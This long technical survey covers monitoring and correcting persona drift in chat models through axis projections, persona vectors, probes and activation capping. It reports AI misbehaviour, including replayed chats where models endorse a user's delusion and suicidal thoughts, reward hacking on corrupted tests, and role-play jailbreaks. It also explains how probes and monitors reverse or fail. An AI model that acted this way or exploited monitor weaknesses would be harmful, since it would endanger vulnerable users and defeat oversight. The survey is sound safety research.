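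### The axis in other languages

The original axis comes from English text. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure in 31 languages, mainly with Qwen 3 32B. They used only 30 roles and 50 questions, but their English axis still had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the 0.969 between two of their own English runs. An operator could therefore reproduce the axis with a small fraction of the original replies.

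Axes from other languages matched the English one less well. Their cosine similarity with it averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Random variation explains only part of the gap, because two Swahili runs agreed at 0.886. The match was generally worse for languages with less text on the web. Chinese was an exception, at 0.62, even though it is one of the most common languages online and the language of Qwen's developers.

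Using the English axis to monitor other languages risks false alarms. Yoo and colleagues projected the default assistant's average activation in each language onto the English axis and compared it with the cut-off for capping. English was above the cut-off, but the other 30 languages were all below it, and those with the least text online were usually the furthest below. An operator who used that cut-off as an alarm threshold would flag a typical normal reply in any of those 30 languages. A lower threshold chosen from English replies would cause fewer false alarms, but the false-positive rate would still be higher for Swahili speakers than for English speakers.

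The lower readings might mean that the assistant persona is weaker in those languages, which would fit with jailbreaks succeeding more often in them. Or the language itself may shift activations along the English axis without changing the character. Translation errors may also have affected the readings, since GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and no native speakers checked them. Whatever the cause, a monitor needs a separate normal range for each language, and preferably a separate axis. The main trends also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, although they were weaker in Llama.

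Another of their results leaves open whether the axis, in any language, separates an adviser from a storyteller or merely advice from literature. They used a technique that estimates which words a direction makes a model more likely to produce. In 26 of the 31 languages, the word most closely tied to the assistant end was "recommendations" or "policies", while Chinese literary terms dominated the other end. Persona and writing style usually change together in the role-play data, because a model playing a bard also writes like one. But the ordinary assistant can write a poem on request without changing persona, and this may be why requests for a particular voice lower the reading.

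### Finer features and smaller models

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts that make up such a direction. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a few active features, many with a recognizable meaning. They had their main model, Gemma 3 4B, answer emotional messages as the default assistant or as one of four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. They also had it write stories.

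The four characters kept many of the assistant's features. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for each character, including the dog. Characters in stories mostly lacked these assistant features. Role-play seems to add something to the assistant without removing it, so a measure of distance from the assistant may miss part of the change.

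The addition included a state that Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes as a character instead of describing one. One feature linked to this state fired in 45% of samples for the English teacher and in at least 97.5% for each of the other three characters. For the default assistant, it fired in 4.3% of samples, but in 23% when the user expressed stress and 16.2% when the user expressed anger. In some of these replies, the assistant became theatrical and added unrequested stage directions.

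This is further evidence, from a different method and different models, that emotional conversations are linked to drift. It also complicates the claim that the latest message matters most, because in longer conversations Gemma entered the immersive state at once, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. How quickly a change shows up in monitoring may depend on the model.

The same feature fired in every sample where the model received the opening of a story and no instruction to write one. Of the cases in this research, this is about the closest to a completion slip. The count covers all tokens, so the feature may sometimes have responded to the opening rather than to what the model wrote. The feature also might not fire at all when a model starts to write an exam paper.

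Danilov and colleagues also built a direction from the assistant to their four characters, but they use it as a measuring scale and don't claim it is the only correct one. It seems sensible to treat the Assistant Axis the same way. Lu and colleagues concede that a straight line probably can't capture everything about the persona, and that some of it may lie in the model's parameters without showing up in its activations.

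The three models they tested also differ from the ones most people use. None was a frontier model even at the time, and the researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. The later studies have similar limits, since Yoo and colleagues used models from the same three families and Danilov and colleagues used smaller ones. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) applied the 275-role procedure to another small model, Olmo 3 7B, but to compare styles of advice, not to look for drift. With a reasoning model, an operator would first have to decide which tokens to average, because the private reasoning often reads like notes to oneself and could have a different normal range on the axis from the answer that follows.

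## Persona vectors and trained probes, and whether they hold when the persona changes

A model playing an angel can score about the same on the Assistant Axis as one playing a demon. A persona vector is a direction for one trait, such as malice or sycophancy, so it could help tell them apart. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 in *Persona Vectors*, and others have since applied it to more models and traits. An operator with labelled examples can instead train a probe to recognize slips directly. Both methods usually start from a model acting as its default assistant. This is a problem for a slip detector because 2026 research suggests that the readings can change meaning once the model takes on another character.

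### Extracting a persona vector

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, set out the procedure they took from Chen and colleagues. A large language model receives a description of the trait and writes five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair brings the trait out and the other suppresses it. The same model writes forty questions that should reveal the trait, half for extracting the vector and half for checking it. The chat model then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt while software records its activations. At a given layer, the persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

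*v* = *m*⁺ − *m*⁻

Here *m*⁺ is the average activation over replies that show the trait, and *m*⁻ is the average over replies that don't. Models sometimes ignore their prompts, so *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* adds a judge model that gives each reply two scores from 0 to 100, one for showing the intended behaviour and one for coherence. The averages exclude replies that score too low on either.

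A monitor projects new activations onto this vector, just as it would onto the Assistant Axis. Suppose that activations have two components, and that flattering replies average (9, 2) and blunt ones (4, 14). The vector is their difference, (5, −12), with length 13. Flattering replies then score 1.6 on average and blunt ones −11.4. A new reply at (8, 3) scores 0.3, close to the flattering average. The midpoint between the two averages is −4.9 rather than zero, so the operator has to set the threshold from recorded replies.

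Researchers usually check a persona vector by adding it to the model's activations and seeing whether the trait appears. When Feng and colleagues did this at twice the vector's normal strength, the average score for carelessness rose from 2.8 to 96.2 out of 100, and nervousness rose from 13.0 to 96.8. Self-interest rose only from 7.7 to 20.8, which they attribute to safety training. Persona-vector scores also seem to track how strong a trait is. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), a Claude Haiku model wrote system prompts that called for a trait at five levels, and the scores rose roughly in line with the level.

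Persona vectors for different traits can overlap. The vectors for "nervous" and "careless" point in partly the same direction, perhaps because nervous people in the training text often make mistakes. A monitor with a vector for each trait may therefore raise several alarms for one change, or an alarm for the wrong trait.

### Which traits the vectors capture

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extracted vectors for 53 traits from two open-weight models. The traits came from therapy, general personality, primary teaching and the work of AI agents. A trait counted as natural if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering added no more than 10 points. It counted as steerable if the model started below 70 and steering added at least 10 points. The rest counted as intractable, because steering had little effect or the procedure produced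 no usable vector.

| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 6 |

The natural traits mostly describe a good assistant. They include empathy, trustworthiness and all nine traits for agents, such as resourcefulness. Sycophancy, hallucination and sarcasm were steerable in both models, and so were some bad habits for a therapist, such as reassuring a patient too early. The therapist's habits are especially relevant because therapy-like conversations were among those where Lu and colleagues saw the most drift.

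Steerable traits are probably easier to monitor. Their projections should normally be low, so drift would appear as a rise, whereas drift away from a trait the model naturally shows would appear as a fall. But successful steering is only indirect evidence that monitoring will work, because it shows that adding the vector produces the trait, not that the projection rises whenever the trait appears for some other reason.

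Safety training can also make the monitor harder to build. When a system prompt contained the word "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to write any example replies, so Zeng and colleagues had nothing to average. They had to take the vector from a further-trained version of the model. The vector also worked in the original model, although that model still sometimes refused in its private reasoning. An operator may have the same problem with any trait the developer has trained hard against, and these are often the traits most worth detecting.

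*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann et al., 2026) came closer to live monitoring, with less encouraging results. The researchers built vectors for eight styles of reasoning, such as planner and verifier, and projected the activation at every generated token onto each one. For each paragraph, a judge model chose a style label, and the researchers ranked the eight vectors by their average projection. A paragraph scored 1 if the vector for the judge's label ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, and so on. Random ranking would average 0.34. The vectors averaged between 0.35 and 0.54 across four models, and they beat a fixed ranking of the labels from most to least common in only two of those models.

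The projections helped predict whether the model's final answer was right, but random directions did about as well. A paragraph can plan and verify at once, so telling styles of reasoning apart may be harder than telling a cruel character from a kind one. Still, comparing a vector with random directions takes little work, and an operator should do it before attributing an alarm to the trait the vector is named after.

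### Training a probe

A probe learns its direction from labelled examples. The operator collects, say, 500 replies with slips and 500 without, records an activation *a* for each, and fits a logistic classifier:

*P*(slip) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *a* + *b*))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. If *w* · *a* + *b* is 0, the probability is 0.5, and if it is 2, the probability is 0.88. A probe often separates the training examples better than a persona vector, which uses only the difference between two averages, because a probe can give less weight to components that vary a lot within each group.

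The same flexibility lets a trained probe learn shortcuts. If most of the slips in the training set came from conversations about grief, the probe may learn to detect grief instead. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, trained probes for deception and sycophancy on one dataset at a time and tested them on others. The probes transferred unevenly. The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and probes worked well within a cluster but poorly between the two.

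A reply has one activation per token, so the operator also has to choose how to combine them, which researchers call pooling. Last-token pooling uses only the activation at the end, mean pooling averages them all, and maximum pooling scores every token and keeps the highest score. The choice matters most for short slips. Imagine a reply of 200 tokens in which *w* · *a* + *b* is −3 everywhere except for ten tokens in the middle, where the model writes as the user and the value is 4. These are the resulting probabilities:

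| Pooling | Combined value | Probability of a slip |
|---|---:|---:|
| Last token | −3 | 0.05 |
| Mean | −2.65 | 0.07 |
| Maximum | 4 | 0.98 |

Only maximum pooling detects the slip, but it is also the most prone to false alarms, because one odd token is enough to trigger it and a longer reply has more chances to contain one. Mean pooling suits persona drift better, since a change of character should affect most of the reply. Mahadik and Skapars used mean pooling for their main results. In their preliminary tests, last-token pooling and a learned weighting of the tokens seemed to transfer better between datasets, but they had not compared the options systematically.

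### Telling a chat model from its base

Trait directions appear well before post-training, so their absence can't be used as a sign that a chat model has gone back to behaving like its base. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 checkpoints saved during the pre-training of OLMo-3 7B. Because base models don't reliably follow system prompts, the researchers had the model continue descriptions of a character called Alex. The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and the directions may form even earlier. The humour vector developed much more slowly and barely worked by the end of pre-training.

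The early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they still changed the behaviour of the finished chat model. Results were broadly similar for a second model, Apertus 8B, except that vectors for the evil trait from before 13 trillion tokens of pre-training had almost no effect on the Apertus chat model.

A high reading on a persona vector therefore doesn't show which kind of model is writing. A base model continuing a villain's monologue and a chat model that has drifted into a villain persona might both score high on malice. Other kinds of direction also carry over from base to chat models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reviews earlier research in which probes trained on a base model often worked on its chat version. Sparse autoencoders trained on base models also reconstructed chat models' activations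 only 7% to 8% worse in three model families, although an older small Gemma model was an exception.

Post-training changes these directions somewhat. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied a direction that tracks whether an Olmo model is being tested. The direction was almost identical across three stages of post-training, with cosines of at least 0.998, but its cosine with the base model's direction was 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model.

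Knowing where the change occurs may be more useful to a monitor. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained probes to recognize who had written a passage, then compared base and post-trained models. Post-training had little effect on probes that read the passage. Probes at the last position before the answer transferred only partially between the two versions, and in one case hardly at all. This suggests looking for chat-like or base-like behaviour where the reply begins, which is also where Lin and colleagues found the largest differences in token probabilities.

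A probe for detecting slips would be better trained only on the chat model's own replies, with completion slips as positive examples and ordinary answers as negative ones. A classifier trained on activations from both the base model and the chat model would learn to detect the effects of their different parameters. The chat model's parameters stay the same during a slip, so that classifier might still label the activations as the chat model's after the text had turned into a web page. Truncated prompts or missing role markers could provoke slips for the training set, but the probe might then learn to recognize those prompts instead of the slips, so some of the test cases should have other causes.

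A role probe could be a starting point for detecting user messages that the model invents within its own turn. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on attacks hidden in a model's input, trains a logistic classifier to predict the role (system, user, assistant or tool) from the activations. The training texts are the same web documents placed under different role markers, so the probe can't rely on the topic. A monitor could run such a probe on the assistant's turn and raise an alarm when it predicts "user". This would work only if the activations depend partly on who the text sounds like. If they depend only on the marker, the probe would still classify an invented user message as the assistant's.

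### The same trait under another persona

The main objection to all of these methods is that researchers usually extract the directions from the default assistant, and those directions may not hold under other personas. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, extracted trait vectors both from the default assistant and while prompts had the model play other characters. The same trait, such as assertiveness, had a different direction under a different persona. The larger the mismatch, the more steering effects and probe performance differed. The paper concludes that probes may degrade as a model moves away from the default assistant, which is when a slip detector has to work.

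Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) report more detailed and somewhat more hopeful results in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks and used its choices to calculate how much it favoured each of 6,000 tasks. They then trained a linear probe to predict these preferences from the activation at the end of each request. On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the default assistant's preferences. They also had the model play six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and a cruel man called Damien Kross, and measured each one's preferences separately.

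The assistant's probe partly carried over to other characters. Kross's preferences were slightly negatively correlated with the assistant's (−0.15), yet the assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. In all 42 combinations of a probe from one character and activations from another, the probe did better than assuming that the two characters had the same preferences.

But the errors were systematic. In the 30 combinations that didn't involve the assistant, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the preferences of the character the model was playing, and 0.67 with those of the character the probe was trained on. So a probe's predictions tend to match what its original character would have preferred. The slacker's probe was the most accurate on its own character but the least accurate on the others, so high accuracy on the original character didn't guarantee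 accuracy on the rest.

A probe's reading can also reverse when the persona changes. Gilg and colleagues' probe was trained only on choices between tasks, yet it scored true statements 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones. When the prompt made Gemma a compulsive liar, false statements scored 1.84 standard deviations higher than true ones. The probe also scored harmless replies above harmful ones for the assistant, but harmful ones above harmless ones for Kross. In Qwen 3.5 122B, the other model they studied, the gap in favor of harmless replies shrank under Kross but did not reverse.

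In one sense the probe still worked, because it tracked what the current character favoured. But a high score doesn't always mean that a statement is honest or harmless. An operator who had validated the probe on the assistant would be falsely reassured by the high scores it gave the liar's false statements.

Transfer almost disappeared in both directions when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it (correlations of −0.10 and 0.05). A slip involves no further training, so it is closer to the prompted characters, but a model that drifts without being asked could still behave differently from both the prompted and the trained models.

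### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A conversation can reverse a probe's reading even when nobody assigns the model a persona, as Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in January 2026 in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wrote yes-or-no questions, half with the correct answer "Yes" and half with "No". They appended each question to a conversation twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. A logistic classifier trained on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, learned to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

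They summarized the result as a margin, which is the classifier's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one, summed over all the questions. If the correct answer scores 3 and the wrong one −2, that question contributes 5. A negative total means the classifier now rates the wrong answers as more factual.

In the first test, a short exchange, the user declares "opposite day" and the model gives two wrong answers. In Gemma 3 27B the margin turned negative, and a similar direction for ethical judgements also reversed. This could mean the classifier had only learned which answer the model was about to give. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so the classifier had to find a direction that worked in both settings.

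They then replayed two longer conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The improved direction still worked for general science questions but reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. These are the percentages it got right:

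| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

A conversation about consciousness that Gemma itself took part in had a similar effect, so the reversal did not depend on using another model's script. Science-fiction stories changed the readings much less, even stories about a model becoming conscious. In a scripted argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the reading swung with each change of speaker. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's activations adjust to whatever role it is playing at that moment. The swings support this interpretation, since a lasting change in what the model treats as true would not reverse with the next message.

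The problem seems to be worse in larger models. The reversal was clear in the 27B and 12B versions of Gemma 3, but the 4B version changed little, possibly because it makes less use of long conversations. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but the researchers couldn't run the consciousness test on it because it got only 52% of those questions right at the start. They tested only a few conversations and chose dramatic ones, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Asking the questions may also have influenced the role the model was playing.

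The experiments covered factuality and ethics, but not the Assistant Axis or persona vectors for traits such as sycophancy. Those directions could be more stable. However, researchers find them in much the same way, by comparing activations from short exchanges, and then apply them to long conversations, so it would be risky to assume that they are unaffected.

### Possible remedies

The most obvious remedy is to extract the direction under many personas. Gilg and colleagues tested this with the training data fixed at 2,000 tasks. The average correlation on other personas rose from 0.49 with one persona in the training data to 0.71 with four. However, the operator still has to measure each persona's preferences.

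Mahadik and Skapars also used many personas, but to shrink the probe's input. For deception, they had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as an archivist. They ran a principal component analysis on the characters' average activations and projected each reply in the datasets onto the first three components. They then trained the probe on those three numbers instead of the full activation, which leaves it far fewer shortcuts to learn.

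Across ten datasets for deception and sycophancy, these probes usually transferred better than ordinary ones, with the largest gains where ordinary probes had done worst. They sometimes did worse on the dataset they were trained on. Adding more characters did not always help. Each test set contained 22 to 201 examples, so individual comparisons are noisy. The experiment varied the dataset, not the model's persona, so it supports the remedy only indirectly.

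Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that training on varied settings has limits. They trained their direction on both normal and opposite-day conversations, and it still reversed in conversations about consciousness and chakras. Varied training protects best against the kinds of change it includes, and an operator cannot list every character a model might drift into.

Another remedy is to recalibrate the monitor as the conversation goes on, though little direct evidence supports this. The simplest version, which takes the normal range from the last few replies, would miss gradual drift because the range would move along with the readings. Setting a separate range for each turn number, based on ordinary conversations, avoids that problem. But readings can reverse from one message to the next, as they did in the argument between two models, so the turn number is a poor guide to what a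 reading means.

It might be better to check the direction against known answers. At intervals, the operator could copy the conversation, append some questions with their correct and wrong answers, and see whether the margin is still positive. The questions would have to fit the conversation, because readings on general science questions stayed nearly normal while readings on the conversation's topic reversed. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model draft their questions and then filtered them by hand. Filtering by hand would be too slow for a live service, so software would have to do it.

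A reversal found this way could serve as an alarm, since it suggests that the model has taken on a role. A result from Gilg and colleagues suggests a way to find reversals without asking extra questions. They trained a second probe on the output of a separate embedding model, which received the same conversation but was not playing the character. The two probes agreed about harmful and harmless replies while Gemma was the assistant. When Gemma played Kross, only the probe on its own activations reversed. A monitor could run both probes and raise an alarm when they disagree. It would miss some cases, because the embedding model's probe also reversed when the prompt told the model to lie. Nobody appears to have tested this method on a conversation that drifted without being prompted to.

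## Activation capping: correcting the model while it generates

An operator who can read a chat model's activations can usually change them too, so software can correct a drifting model partway through a reply without waiting for someone to respond to an alarm. Lu and colleagues developed a method for this called activation capping, which keeps the model's projection on the Assistant Axis from falling below a set minimum.

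### Constant steering and capping

An older method, constant steering, adds the same vector to the activation of every token. If *h* is the activation, *v* is a unit vector pointing towards the default assistant and *s* is a fixed strength, the rule is

*h* ← *h* + *s* · *v*

where the arrow means that the right-hand side replaces *h*. Lu and colleagues tried this first. Pushing models towards the assistant made them give fewer harmful answers, usually because they redirected the user to something harmless. But the push is equally strong when nothing is wrong, and Anthropic gives the risk to the model's abilities as the reason for developing a lighter method.

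*Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026) describes another problem with constant pushes, in models that generate speech. Such a model takes its own earlier output as input, so the pushes can build up until the activations leave the range seen in training. The paper's solution is to set the projection to a target value at every step, so the correction shrinks to zero as the model reaches the target.

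Capping is less strict, because it sets only a lower limit:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection and *τ* is the floor. Above the floor, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Below it, the rule adds just enough of *v* to bring the projection up to *τ*. Here are two tokens with the invented axis used earlier, *v* = (0.6, 0.8), and a floor of 7.0:

| | First token | Second token |
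|---|---:|---:|
| Activation | (8, 4) | (5, 4) |
| Projection | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| min(projection − 7.0, 0) | 0 | −0.8 |
| Activation after capping | (8, 4) | (5.48, 4.64) |
| Projection after capping | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Projection after constant steering with *s* = 0.8 | 8.8 | 7.0 |

Both methods correct the second token by the same amount, but constant steering also pushes the first one, which needed no correction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) specifies that the vector must have length one. With the unscaled axis (3, 4), the correction would be 25 times too large.

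The name "activation capping" is slightly confusing, since a cap is normally an upper limit and Lu and colleagues' method sets a lower one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) uses "cap" for an upper limit and "floor" for a lower one.

### Choosing the layers and the floor

Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so Lu and colleagues capped several neighbouring layers at once, each with its own axis. They tried blocks of different widths and depths, and got the best results with layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

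To set the floor, the researchers collected projections from 912,000 replies in which the models acted as the default assistant or as other characters. They compared the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these projections as possible floors. The 25th, which was close to the default assistant's average, best balanced reducing harmful answers with preserving the models' abilities.

Anyone copying this setting should check which end the percentiles count from. The default assistant is near the high end of the axis, so its average should be well above the 25th percentile, counted from the bottom, of a collection with so much role-play. The paper's appendix also describes the 1st percentile as stricter than the 25th, which makes sense for a floor only if counting starts at the assistant's end. Counting up from the bottom would set the floor much too low, and the cap would rarely take effect.

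*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a similar floor but places it midway between the tails of two distributions of readings, one from when a model describes a concept in coherent English and one from when it acts the concept out. For persona drift, the two distributions could come from ordinary replies and known slips. This would probably alter fewer normal tokens, but it requires examples of slips.

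### Effect on harmful answers

The main test used 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to help with something harmful. Without capping, these prompts drew harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same harmful questions alone. Lu and colleagues report that capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, while Anthropic puts the reduction at roughly 50%. If the larger reduction applied across that range, about 26% to 35% of the answers would still be harmful.

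Scores stayed about the same, and a few rose slightly, on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the researchers chose the best setting using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the results may slightly overstate how well the method blocks jailbreaks while preserving scores. In a related experiment with a different axis, scores were 2% to 3% lower when they used a faster software library instead of their usual one, so an operator would need to repeat the benchmarks on its own software.

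The user asked for the character in these jailbreaks, so they are not slips. The test shows that capping can weaken a persona even when the prompt instructs the model to adopt it, which is arguably harder than correcting unprompted drift. However, a single hostile prompt is very different from a long conversation about grief, and the evidence on such conversations is limited to a few case studies.

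Nor is it clear that capping works better than constant steering. Meek and colleagues compared them on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is graded. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and the original tasks as a check on its abilities. Each figure comes from 60 runs:

| Method | Cheated on corrupted tasks | Solved original tasks |
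|---|---:|---:|
| No intervention | 27% | 75% |
| Moderate cap | 3% | 77% |
| Strict cap | 0% | 73% |
| Weak constant steering | 3% | 72% |
| Stronger constant steering | 0% | 77% |
| Written rules against cheating | 2% | 77% |

The differences between the methods are well within the margin of error. Meek and colleagues see advantages in capping because it makes smaller changes to fewer tokens and keeps activations in a more predictable range. Those are reasonable arguments, but capping had no measurable benefit in this experiment. Persona drift could also differ from cheating, which may show up as brief spikes in the readings. In a conversation that has drifted far, most tokens would be below the floor, so capping would act on nearly all of them.

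### Two replayed conversations

Lu and colleagues tested how capping affects drift by replaying conversations that had gone wrong, sending the same user messages to a capped model. In the original conversations, a person or another language model had played the user.

In one conversation, the user talked to Qwen about whether it was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but the user kept insisting that something more was going on, and Qwen's projection fell as it began to agree. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality", and later called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With activation capping, Qwen discussed consciousness more cautiously, did not encourage the delusion and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.

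In the other, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama. Llama's replies were careful at first, but it eventually claimed a special relationship with the user. When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea and did not treat it as an emergency. With capping, Llama remained supportive, suggested contact with other people and treated the suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. The researchers don't claim that these replies were the best way to help someone at risk.

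Both changes are large and in the right direction, but these are selected examples, and the user's messages were fixed in advance. A real user might have pushed harder against a more cautious model, or calmed down. We would get a better estimate of how often capping helps by replaying many conversations several times each, with a simulated user who reacts to the new replies.

A third replay, in which the user told Qwen to play a broker of insider-trading information, shows how the effect of capping spreads through a conversation. The projection dropped at once without capping but stayed in the assistant's range with it. The researchers measured the projection at a middle layer and capped only later layers, so the cap could not have changed the measurement directly. The projection must have stayed high because the capped model had written different text, which then became part of its input.

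### Using the corrections as an alarm

The cap acts only when a projection is below the floor. The software already computes the size of the gap, so logging it takes almost no extra work. An operator could record the share of tokens corrected in each reply, or the total size of the corrections.

Lu and colleagues did not test these records as an alarm. Meek and colleagues noticed that readings from their own direction were especially volatile shortly before the model cheated. They suggest that the highest reading may predict cheating better than the average, but their study did not focus on monitoring.

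With the floor near the assistant's average, normal replies would contain many corrections, so a single one means very little. A useful alarm would need a second, lower threshold or a running sum of the corrections. It should also use the projection from before the correction, since afterwards every token's projection is at or above the floor. Capping also changes the text, so a capped model may never drift far enough to trigger an alarm set on an uncapped one. The operator would have to set the normal range again with the cap on.

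A restored projection also doesn't guarantee restored behaviour. When Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B towards the assistant, its projection rose steadily with steering strength, but its score for sounding like an assistant fell by 0.24 points on a scale from 0 to 3. They used constant steering only at layer 32, whereas Lu and colleagues capped eight later layers, so the result doesn't show that capping would fail. An operator should still check the replies as well as the log.

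### Costs to normal replies and fiction

Anthropic says capping acts only when activations move outside the normal range and doesn't affect most behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with a floor near the assistant's average. If the readings of normal tokens were spread symmetrically around that average, the cap would alter about half of them. If they followed a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the average correction over all tokens would be about 0.4*σ*. A capped model would therefore score higher on the axis than the same model normally does. Lu and colleagues do not report the share of normal tokens that the cap altered. The benchmark scores suggest that most of these changes do little harm, at least to the abilities the benchmarks measure.

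Capping could impair the model more in any language where normal replies score lower on the English axis, unless the operator sets a separate floor for that language.

None of the four benchmarks measures creative writing or role-play, the abilities capping is most likely to harm. A user who asks for a ghost story wants text from the end of the axis farthest from the assistant. Steering towards the assistant made models more resistant to role-play prompts. The capped Qwen still accepted the part of the broker, but pointed the user towards legal options, so a capped model might still play a character, only more responsibly.

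Meek and colleagues provide more direct evidence that such corrections affect fiction. They had their model write short stories in which the main character has something to lose by answering a question honestly, and steered it along a reward-hacking direction derived from programming transcripts. Steering towards reward hacking made the characters lie more often, and steering away from it made them somewhat more honest. However, they steered the model constantly, and nobody has shown that capping along the Assistant Axis has the same effect.

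An operator could switch the cap off whenever someone asks for a character, but the jailbreaks in the main test also began with such a request. The drawbacks of capping may be acceptable for a tax-help service but not for a writing tool. Lu and colleagues describe putting capping into production as an open challenge. Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026) lets visitors chat with normal and capped versions of Llama 3.3 70B side by side, but it is a research demonstration.

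### Stopping or regenerating the reply

Operators who use a model through an ordinary API can't change its activations, but they can act on an alarm. The simplest response is to stop generation, as Anthropic's API sometimes did during the Claude Opus 5 glitch. This works well for completion slips, because the text after the slip is usually worthless. If the model has finished its answer and started to write the user's next message, the operator can delete the extra text and keep the answer. A programming tool also has to hold back any action until the check is complete. Otherwise, if the model invents an instruction to publish an article, the tool might publish it before the operator can delete the instruction.

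Regenerating the reply works when a slip is rare and random. If one reply in 1,000 slips and the attempts are independent, only one in a million will slip twice in a row. Regenerating works poorly when the input causes the slip. In one test of the glitch, 9 of 12 requests produced invented documents. At that rate, three independent attempts would all fail about 42% of the time (0.75³). Regenerating also does little to correct persona drift if earlier drifted replies remain in the conversation.

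### Reminding the model of its role

The operator can instead restore the original instructions or add a reminder. In tests through the API, a short explanation of the chat setting was enough to prevent the invented documents that the glitch produced. Ding and colleagues compared several versions of the reminder described earlier, which tells the model that it is an AI assistant without preferences, as a remedy for drift in long programming sessions.

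All four Claude models in this comparison scored higher when the reminder came in a recent user message than when it was in the system prompt. For Sonnet 4.5, the scores were 3.00 and 2.57 out of 3. Sonnet 4.5 still had the maximum score 20 exchanges after the reminder, and Sonnet 5 stayed close to the maximum about 100 messages later. Repeating the reminder every 30 messages made little difference. Restating the original goal of the session worked less well, and its effect faded.

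A reminder has to address whatever went wrong. A reminder about identity alone restored the assistant's way of talking about itself, but the models followed a strict formatting instruction only about 30% of the time. Adding one correctly formatted example raised this to at least 93%. On other formatting tasks, an unrelated exchange about converting units helped about as much as the full reminder, so part of the benefit seems to come from any short, disciplined exchange.

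Programming tools often replace the older part of a long session with a summary, a step called compaction. Waiting for compaction is not a substitute for activation capping, because the average drift barely changed across 169 compactions.

A user's instructions can weaken the effect of a reminder. When Meek and colleagues tested written rules against cheating, one added sentence from the user, saying that any rule preventing the tests from passing did not apply, undid most of the improvement. They argue that changing activations is more robust, but their reported comparison does not include a steered model given the same sentence. A user who has become attached to a drifted character might tell it to ignore the reminder.

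Ordinary questions may sometimes bring the model back to its assistant persona without capping. In the uncapped version of the insider-trading conversation, Qwen answered several requests for explanations, and its projection returned to the assistant's range. It then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the runs, although it had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests.

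### Passing the conversation on

A second model can take over, but it may pick up the drift from the transcript. Ding and colleagues tested this indirectly by giving 23 models a long session from Claude Code. Of the 19 models made by companies other than Anthropic, 14 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the session than after meaningless text. It would be safer to give the new model the user's latest request and the necessary facts, without the old replies.

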